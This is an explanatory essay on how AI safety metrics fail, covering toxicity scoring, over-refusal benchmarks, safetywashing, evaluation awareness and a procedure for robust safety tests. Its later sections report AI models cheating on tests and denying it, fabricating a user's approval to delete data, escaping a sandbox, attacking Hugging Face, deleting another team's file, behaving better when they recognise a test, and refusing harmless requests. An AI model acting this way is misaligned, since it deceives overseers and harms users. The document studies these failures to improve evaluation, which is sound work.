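RobustBench remains the most widely adopted benchmark of its kind, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). But its entries differ in design, training budget and use of synthetic data, so it is hard to tell whether a gain came from a better training method or a bigger budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work suggesting that the score will level off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people too.

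Even standard searches can be faulty in practice. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) measured how close each search came to the best results that any search had found. The same search scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library would overestimate a classifier's robustness.

Language models make the problem harder. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that image classifiers at least had a well-defined task, whereas researchers can't easily specify what a general-purpose chatbot should withstand.

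### Toxicity scores and the text they penalise

Since 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run a free service called Perspective API that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective is a learned metric, like COMET, and Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people had rated.

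RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark released in 2020, uses Perspective to grade language models. A model continues each of 100,000 sentence openings 25 times. One of its two scores is the share of openings with at least one continuation rated above 0.5 for toxicity. This is a strict standard, since a model with a 1% chance of writing something toxic each time would fail on 22% of openings.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested how far simple methods could lower the score. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they filtered documents with high Perspective scores out of a model's training data, used a separate classifier to reject toxic outputs, and steered the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. A model using the best earlier method had failed on 17% of the openings that were not themselves toxic, and a combination of the new methods cut this to 1%.

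People then rated samples of the output, and their toxicity ratings also fell, largely in line with Perspective's, so the methods did make the text less toxic. But after the strongest measures, people judged most continuations that Perspective still rated above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective rated above 0.5.

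As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of a classifier's alarms will inevitably be false. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 450 of them and 95 harmless texts, so 17% of its alarms are false. If only ten texts are toxic, it flags nine of them and 100 harmless texts, so 92% of its alarms are false. A developer who keeps trying to lower the score at that point will mostly be removing harmless text.

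The harmless text was often about minority groups or written by them. Welbl and colleagues measured how well each model predicted different kinds of text. The strictest filtering of the training data made predictions worse overall, by about as much as cutting the model to a third of its size. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. It had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, but its predictions worsened more for that text than for text about any other ethnic group. It also fell further behind on tweets in African-American English, which it had already predicted poorly.

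Perspective did not detect this damage because it rates what a model writes, not what the model has become worse at writing. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had reported similar damage a few months earlier. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw's own researchers had reported the underlying bias in 2018, when they found that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

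Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always announcing it, so scores for the same text changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number that counted as toxic had fallen by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. A researcher who compared a new model's score with older published ones could therefore have reported an improvement that came entirely from the update. Translation researchers who copied BLEU scores from earlier papers took a similar risk.

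Researchers kept using Perspective after these findings. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. When developers use Perspective for both, its errors affect the training and then go undetected in the evaluation, as happened with translation systems trained on the metrics later used to rank them.

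Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and does not mention the research on Perspective's faults. After the closure, nobody will be able to use it to check old scores or score new models. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can at least keep studying them. They argue that researchers should build and run the next such tool themselves.

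### Refusing harmless requests

Developers often train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and report what share the chatbots refuse. The goal is a chatbot that doesn't help people do harm but is otherwise useful. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the score fails the same check as τ-bench, where an agent could pass tasks by doing nothing.

Less extreme versions of this are harder to notice. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a chatbot refuses 90% of those and 2% of the rest. Its developer makes it more cautious, and it then refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 30% of the others. The safety score rises by nine points, but the chatbot now refuses about 28,000 more harmless requests along with nine more harmful ones.

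To measure this effect, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 harmful questions, because a chatbot that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones alone. The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that each chatbot refused.

| Chatbot | Refused | Partly refused |
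|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Meta's original instructions | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, no instructions | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

With Meta's instructions, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill an opponent in a video game. It seemed to react to individual words, even when it recognised the harmless context. The test needs both harmless and harmful questions because Mistral 7B, without safety instructions, refused almost none of the harmless ones but also answered some of the most harmful. GPT-4 did best overall and refused all but one of the harmful questions, so a model did not have to refuse many harmless requests to be safe.

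Meta removed Llama 2's default instructions within months, after an early version of the paper and other criticism appeared. Researchers then built larger tests of the same kind, and in 2024 one group published a way to automatically generate harmless requests that look harmful.

Refusal rates can also hide the opposite error. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. The model refused the one that sounded suspicious and answered the other in full. It had learned in training to judge the user's apparent intent, although the risk lay in the information itself.

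In August 2025, two years after XSTest, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 differently. For requests that raise safety concerns, the reward during training is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1. A full answer to a dangerous request might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might earn 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. An answer that explains the risks and gives only general information, which OpenAI calls a safe-completion, might earn 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

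A weakness of the formula is that helpfulness can make up for minor violations. A very helpful answer that breaks the rules slightly, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, would earn 0.45, more than the bare refusal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how strictly the developer scores safety.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe-completions gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and did about as well on the others. On openly malicious requests, it scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain came from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and an explanation a higher one.

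A language model did this grading, so OpenAI also hired people to compare the models' answers to 2,000 requests. Most of these people would not have known OpenAI's rules. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI developed the method it was testing, but the results support its main claim that a chatbot can refuse less without becoming more dangerous.

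Refusals probably became a popular measure because they are easy to count. Röttger's annotators agreed on at least 93.8% of each chatbot's answers, while Welbl's raters agreed only moderately on which texts were toxic. Judging the content of an answer comes closer to measuring safety, but recognising harmful information is harder than recognising a refusal.

Developers still make chatbots refuse some requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on making safe answers more useful, but its own method doesn't change which requests a chatbot refuses. It only adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

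### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A model may also do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title means presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety, whether deliberately or not.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results of each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated a weighted sum for each model:

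capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, sets the weights so that the models' scores differ as much as possible. For 26 chatbots, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of results.

They then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

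ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For each of n models, d is the difference between its two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Ren and colleagues reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant greater safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
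|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | Three bias tests | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | Three sets of prompts | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

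The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so by that standard ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. The negative figures mean more capable models tended to do worse. This is almost true by definition for WMDP, because knowledge counts as a danger on that benchmark.

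The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One measure of this, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96.

The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose model A is always 70% sure and is right 70% of the time, while model B is always 90% sure and is right 85% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, but A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and B's is 0.85 × 0.1² + 0.15 × 0.9² = 0.13. B scores better because it is right more often.

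One objection is that greater capability may make models safer in some ways. A model that knows more medicine should give less dangerous medical advice, and that improvement is real even if it correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models will probably improve on such qualities anyway, so they conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. They cite WMDP as evidence that greater capability makes some dangers worse.

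Both sides can be right because they have different questions. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it repeats falsehoods, whatever the reason, while someone deciding which safety research to fund needs to know what the research added. A high correlation is a problem mainly for the funding decision. It isn't evidence of decoupling, since a higher score may still indicate a safer model. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because random scores would also have one.

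The size of these correlations also depends on which models are tested, as it did with BLEU. The 26 chatbots ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. A benchmark could correlate strongly with capability over that range and still reveal differences in safety between two equally capable models.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers measure this correlation again as training methods change. They are sceptical of relying on instructions for how to use a benchmark properly, because developers ignore them. One part of BBQ, a test of social bias, checks whether a model can answer questions when the text states the answer. Its creators included this part for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

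The most direct way to separate safety from capability is to change only the safety training and compare the results. OpenAI did this when it tested safe-completions training by comparing two otherwise identical models. It also reported that GPT-5 gave safe answers to malicious requests ten percentage points more often than o3. But GPT-5 was also more capable, so that figure can't show how much of the gain came from the new safety training.

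## Running a safety evaluation so that its failure is noticed

A faulty test of programming skill can also distort decisions about safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for judging whether a model could cause severe harm and what safeguards it needs. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it described tracking and forecasting this kind of programming ability as an important part of that framework. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, it added that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

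The two faults that OpenAI found in Verified push the score in opposite directions. Tests that reject correct programs make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. A reader can't tell from the score alone which error is larger.

### Why a failed safety score might last longer

The history of other metrics suggests an argument for expecting failed safety scores to go unnoticed for longer.

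1. Researchers noticed most failures by comparing scores with human judgement, re-running experiments independently, watching live users or testing systems that could not have the skill.
2. Some of these checks are weaker for safety, because serious harms are rare, companies keep their models and data closed, and misconduct can be hard to see.
3. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, so its score can mislead even if it never trained on the test items.
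4. A failed safety score may therefore go unnoticed for longer than a failed translation or search score.

The historical premise fits the known cases, but some translation or search metrics may have failed without anyone noticing, so safety evaluation may not compare as badly with those fields as it seems to.

There is good evidence that some misconduct is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1 found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test runs, and calls this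 an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

Independent checks of a closed model depend on the developer's permission. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, though it also gave outside groups access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach to such access will create meaningful oversight. The access has already been useful, and Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, which occurred once in thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Once the outside group knew what to look for, it searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed.

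Cheating can also be hard to see in the records of a test. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test system's own files. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of one benchmark's logs and 3.4% of another study's successful runs. These figures are not strictly comparable, and newer models may cheat more, but the earlier audits may also have missed a lot of cheating.

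Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable alternative. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which an auditor could more easily mistake for ordinary work.

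### Models that recognise a test

Keeping test items private prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

Anthropic looks for internal evaluation awareness when it audits its models' behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

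These figures don't show that the model behaved better in 43% of the transcripts, because the choice could have been minor or the awareness could have made the model behave worse. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, which readers need in order to decide how far to discount the audit.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a scenario that deliberately offers a chance to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour.

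| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other honeypots in a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that the model had become much better at avoiding recognisable traps, but lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5.

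The work took only a couple of days, and telling a model about a test is not the same as the model working it out. But the result shows how a score could mislead. If a model recognises a share r of the test scenarios, its measured cheating rate is:

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose Fable 5.2 recognises 80% of a benchmark's scenarios and cheats at the two rates in the table. The benchmark would measure a cheating rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%, although the model cheats in 34% of the scenarios it does not recognise. New scenarios in the same style would not correct this error, because the model would probably recognise them too.

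Recognising a test does not distort a model's score if the model behaves the same way regardless. Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same way in both conditions, but only because it cheated at a high rate in each. Developers can also try to change the awareness itself, as Anthropic did with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by inhibiting its internal representations of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves worse after such a change, its ordinary test score was probably too favourable, unless the change damaged the model in other ways.

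### Reasons to expect faster detection

Developers have a record of how people use their systems, which most academic researchers lack. Anthropic's monitoring found misconduct too rare for an ordinary test to measure, and it will find more as usage grows. But an automated monitor mostly finds the kinds of misconduct that its designers thought of. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in its records, but Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, so the lack of findings is weaker evidence that no such deception occurred.

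Some misconduct by AI agents is easy to notice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK evaluation had detected agents taking unauthorised actions online. A test that predicts an attack is much better than detection afterwards, but such incidents still show which safety scores were too reassuring.

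AI has also made tests easier to inspect. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI found that human reviewers agreed with its AI agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases. The agents did worst on tests that were too lenient, reporting fewer than half as many as people did. This matters for safety because a lenient test lets misconduct pass. AI auditors can also be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

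Two coding benchmarks were withdrawn within two years of their release, which shows that a company can act quickly on bad news. But outsiders could read the public tasks and run the tests, which they can't do with a private safety benchmark. Safety scores have a mixed record. Developers moved away from counting refusals fairly quickly but kept using a faulty toxicity score for years.

These replies weaken the prediction that safety failures will take longer to notice, and there are too few cases with known dates to settle it. Harms can still be rare and models can still recognise tests, so a safety evaluation needs checks designed for both problems.

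### A procedure for safety tests

A group that runs a safety test can make its failure easier to notice by taking six steps:

1. Name the target quality and the system that is supposed to have it.
2. Keep at least one measure out of training and model selection.
3. Run a blind baseline, such as an agent that does nothing.
4. Replace some of the test items regularly.
5. Let outsiders repeat the test.
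6. Decide in advance what result would retire it.

It can be hard to tell which system a safety evaluation has tested. Anthropic tests its agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads to get the agent to follow them. Its safeguards pass some risky requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one test of programming agents, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall, but none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is a fair estimate for the product in that setting, but it provides little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

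The target should also include the highest rate of misconduct the developer would tolerate, because that rate determines how many runs the test needs. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs with no misconduct. If its true rate of misconduct is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test can't rule out rates up to about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 incidents.

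For n clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of misconduct is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs. Misconduct that rare has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. The calculation assumes that the testers notice every case. If they notice only half, the limit after 1,000 clean runs doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

### Held-out measures and idle agents

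Anthropic says that, unless marked otherwise, its alignment tests don't share software, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training. This separation is useful because bad behavior learned in training can spread to other tasks. Some of Fable 5.1's training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and related cheating then appeared in tasks that Anthropic had kept out of training.

However, a held-out measure is useful only if it detects something the other measures miss. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks on which agents could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the tests. They looked for cheating with hidden tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files, and compared the results with human review. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection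 only slightly. Safety testers should therefore have people review a random sample of runs, including runs that no detector flagged. Otherwise they can't estimate how much misconduct all the detectors miss.

A baseline agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on any test that counts only misconduct, just as a chatbot that refuses everything does on a refusal test. Testers should therefore report how often each agent completes its task honestly as well as how often it misbehaves.

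A similar baseline can check whether test scenarios are too recognisable. Testers could train a simple classifier on word counts to distinguish the opening instructions of their scenarios from those of real tasks. If the classifier can tell them apart, a capable model probably can too. As with other blind baselines, a poor score would not prove that the scenarios are realistic.

### Checking a score on fresh scenarios

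A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test as developers learn to defend against it. Gray Swan, a security company, supplies Anthropic with a program called Shade that learns to attack agents in 40 programming scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan produced a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against four Claude models without their extra protection against prompt injection.

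| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 was second best against the earlier attacker and worst against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the new test much easier for attackers than real conditions, because the attacking program practises on the same scenarios it is scored on, so the high percentages are not forecasts of what would happen in real use. But a developer choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would have picked a different model depending on which score they used.

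Fresh scenarios can also show how much of an improvement is limited to the old ones. Suppose testers run an old and a new model 1,000 times each on public scenarios and 1,000 times each on fresh ones, and find these rates of misconduct:

| Model | Public scenarios | Fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 8% | 8% |
| New | 1% | 6% |

The new model's two rates differ by 5 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is:

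SE = √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/1,000) = 0.0081, or 0.81 points

The gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be luck. The new model looks seven points better than the old one on public scenarios but only two points better on fresh ones. The two-point improvement is less than two standard errors, so it might not be real.

Testing the old model on the fresh scenarios is essential. If its rate there had been 13%, misconduct would have fallen by seven points on both sets, and the fresh scenarios would simply have been harder. The ImageNet replication found something similar, as systems scored lower on new photographs but the progress from one system to the next was real.

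Independence is a strong assumption, because testers often repeat a few scenarios many times. Suppose each set has 25 scenarios with 40 runs each, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and the gap shrinks from six standard errors to about 2.8. This is still good evidence, but adding scenarios would have helped more than adding runs per scenario.

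### Outside re-runs and conditions for retirement

Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have the same model version and settings and the full records, because small differences matter. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs for Anthropic, labelled "without thinking", had let the models reason before answering because a default setting had changed. Such errors are harder for others to find when the test items are private. A reasonable compromise is to give the items to a second organisation under a confidentiality agreement and publish them when they are no longer in use.

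Evaluators also need to agree on what the results would mean before anyone sees them. In Anthropic's tests using simulated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the scores were close to the maximum and Claude had simulated the campaigns' targets.

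Both objections are sound, but Anthropic knew about the simulated targets before it ran the test. It could have stated beforehand what it would do if a score neared the maximum, such as treating the threshold as reached until a better test was ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the next model's biology tests. He agrees that the results did not justify a higher risk level but wants Anthropic to specify which results would have justified one.

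Retirement conditions can be just as specific. A group might agree to stop relying on a score if any of these things happens:

- A new model does worse on fresh scenarios than on public ones by more than three standard errors, and the old model does not.
- Human reviewers find that the detectors miss more than a fifth of the misconduct.
- Telling a model that it is in a test cuts its misconduct by more than half.
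- The five best models score too close together to rank reliably.

The exact limits should depend on the decision the score informs. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2's cheating fell by about four-fifths, which would have met the condition about test recognition. The group should also name the person who must act and say what evidence will replace the score in the meantime.

### Gray Swan's tracker

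On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. That benchmark's score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

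| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The benchmark has a clear target and easily distinguishes the best models from the worst, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval and the result for Gemini 4 Neon is equally uncertain, the two models' scores differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. Each score is also an average over chosen scenarios, so Astra's score of 0.8% doesn't mean that it cheats on 0.8% of the tasks people give it.

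An agent that did nothing would have a cheating rate of 0% and beat Astra, so readers should compare each model's cheating rate with how often it completes the task. They should also compare results across the tracker's benchmarks. Google's newest models did worse than the leaders on cheating but, as Faisal reports, were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which protects them from contamination. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A customer could learn what kinds of scenarios the company tends to write, then prepare for them without seeing the tracker's items. A second set of scenarios, written by people outside the company, would show whether this has happened.

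Test recognition could also affect the ranking. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cheating rate on the tracker, but on the honeypot benchmark that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The scenarios differ, so neither result disproves the other. Gray Swan could investigate by repeating its scenarios and telling the model in one added sentence that it is being tested. If cheating then fell sharply, that would suggest the model's score depends heavily on whether it suspects a test.

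Gray Swan's public competitions give it a good supply of new attacks for testing safeguards. It has run 19 since September 2024. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of them succeeded. However, a benchmark built from these attacks is biased against the models in the competitions. Anthropic notes that those models usually do worse on it because people tailored the attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. Readers of any ranking based on such attacks need to know which models the attacks were developed against.

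Safeguard scores also depend on how persistent an attacker is. Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons fail in 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, so Gray Swan has to measure the risk from repeated attacks directly.

Outsiders can check part of this work, because Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, accepts reports of errors and keeps a log of changes. They can't check whether a private scenario is fair or whether the scoring missed a cheat. Publishing old scenarios with full records of the runs would let them check both. The cheating benchmark may soon need new scenarios anyway, since Astra is within one percentage point of a perfect score.
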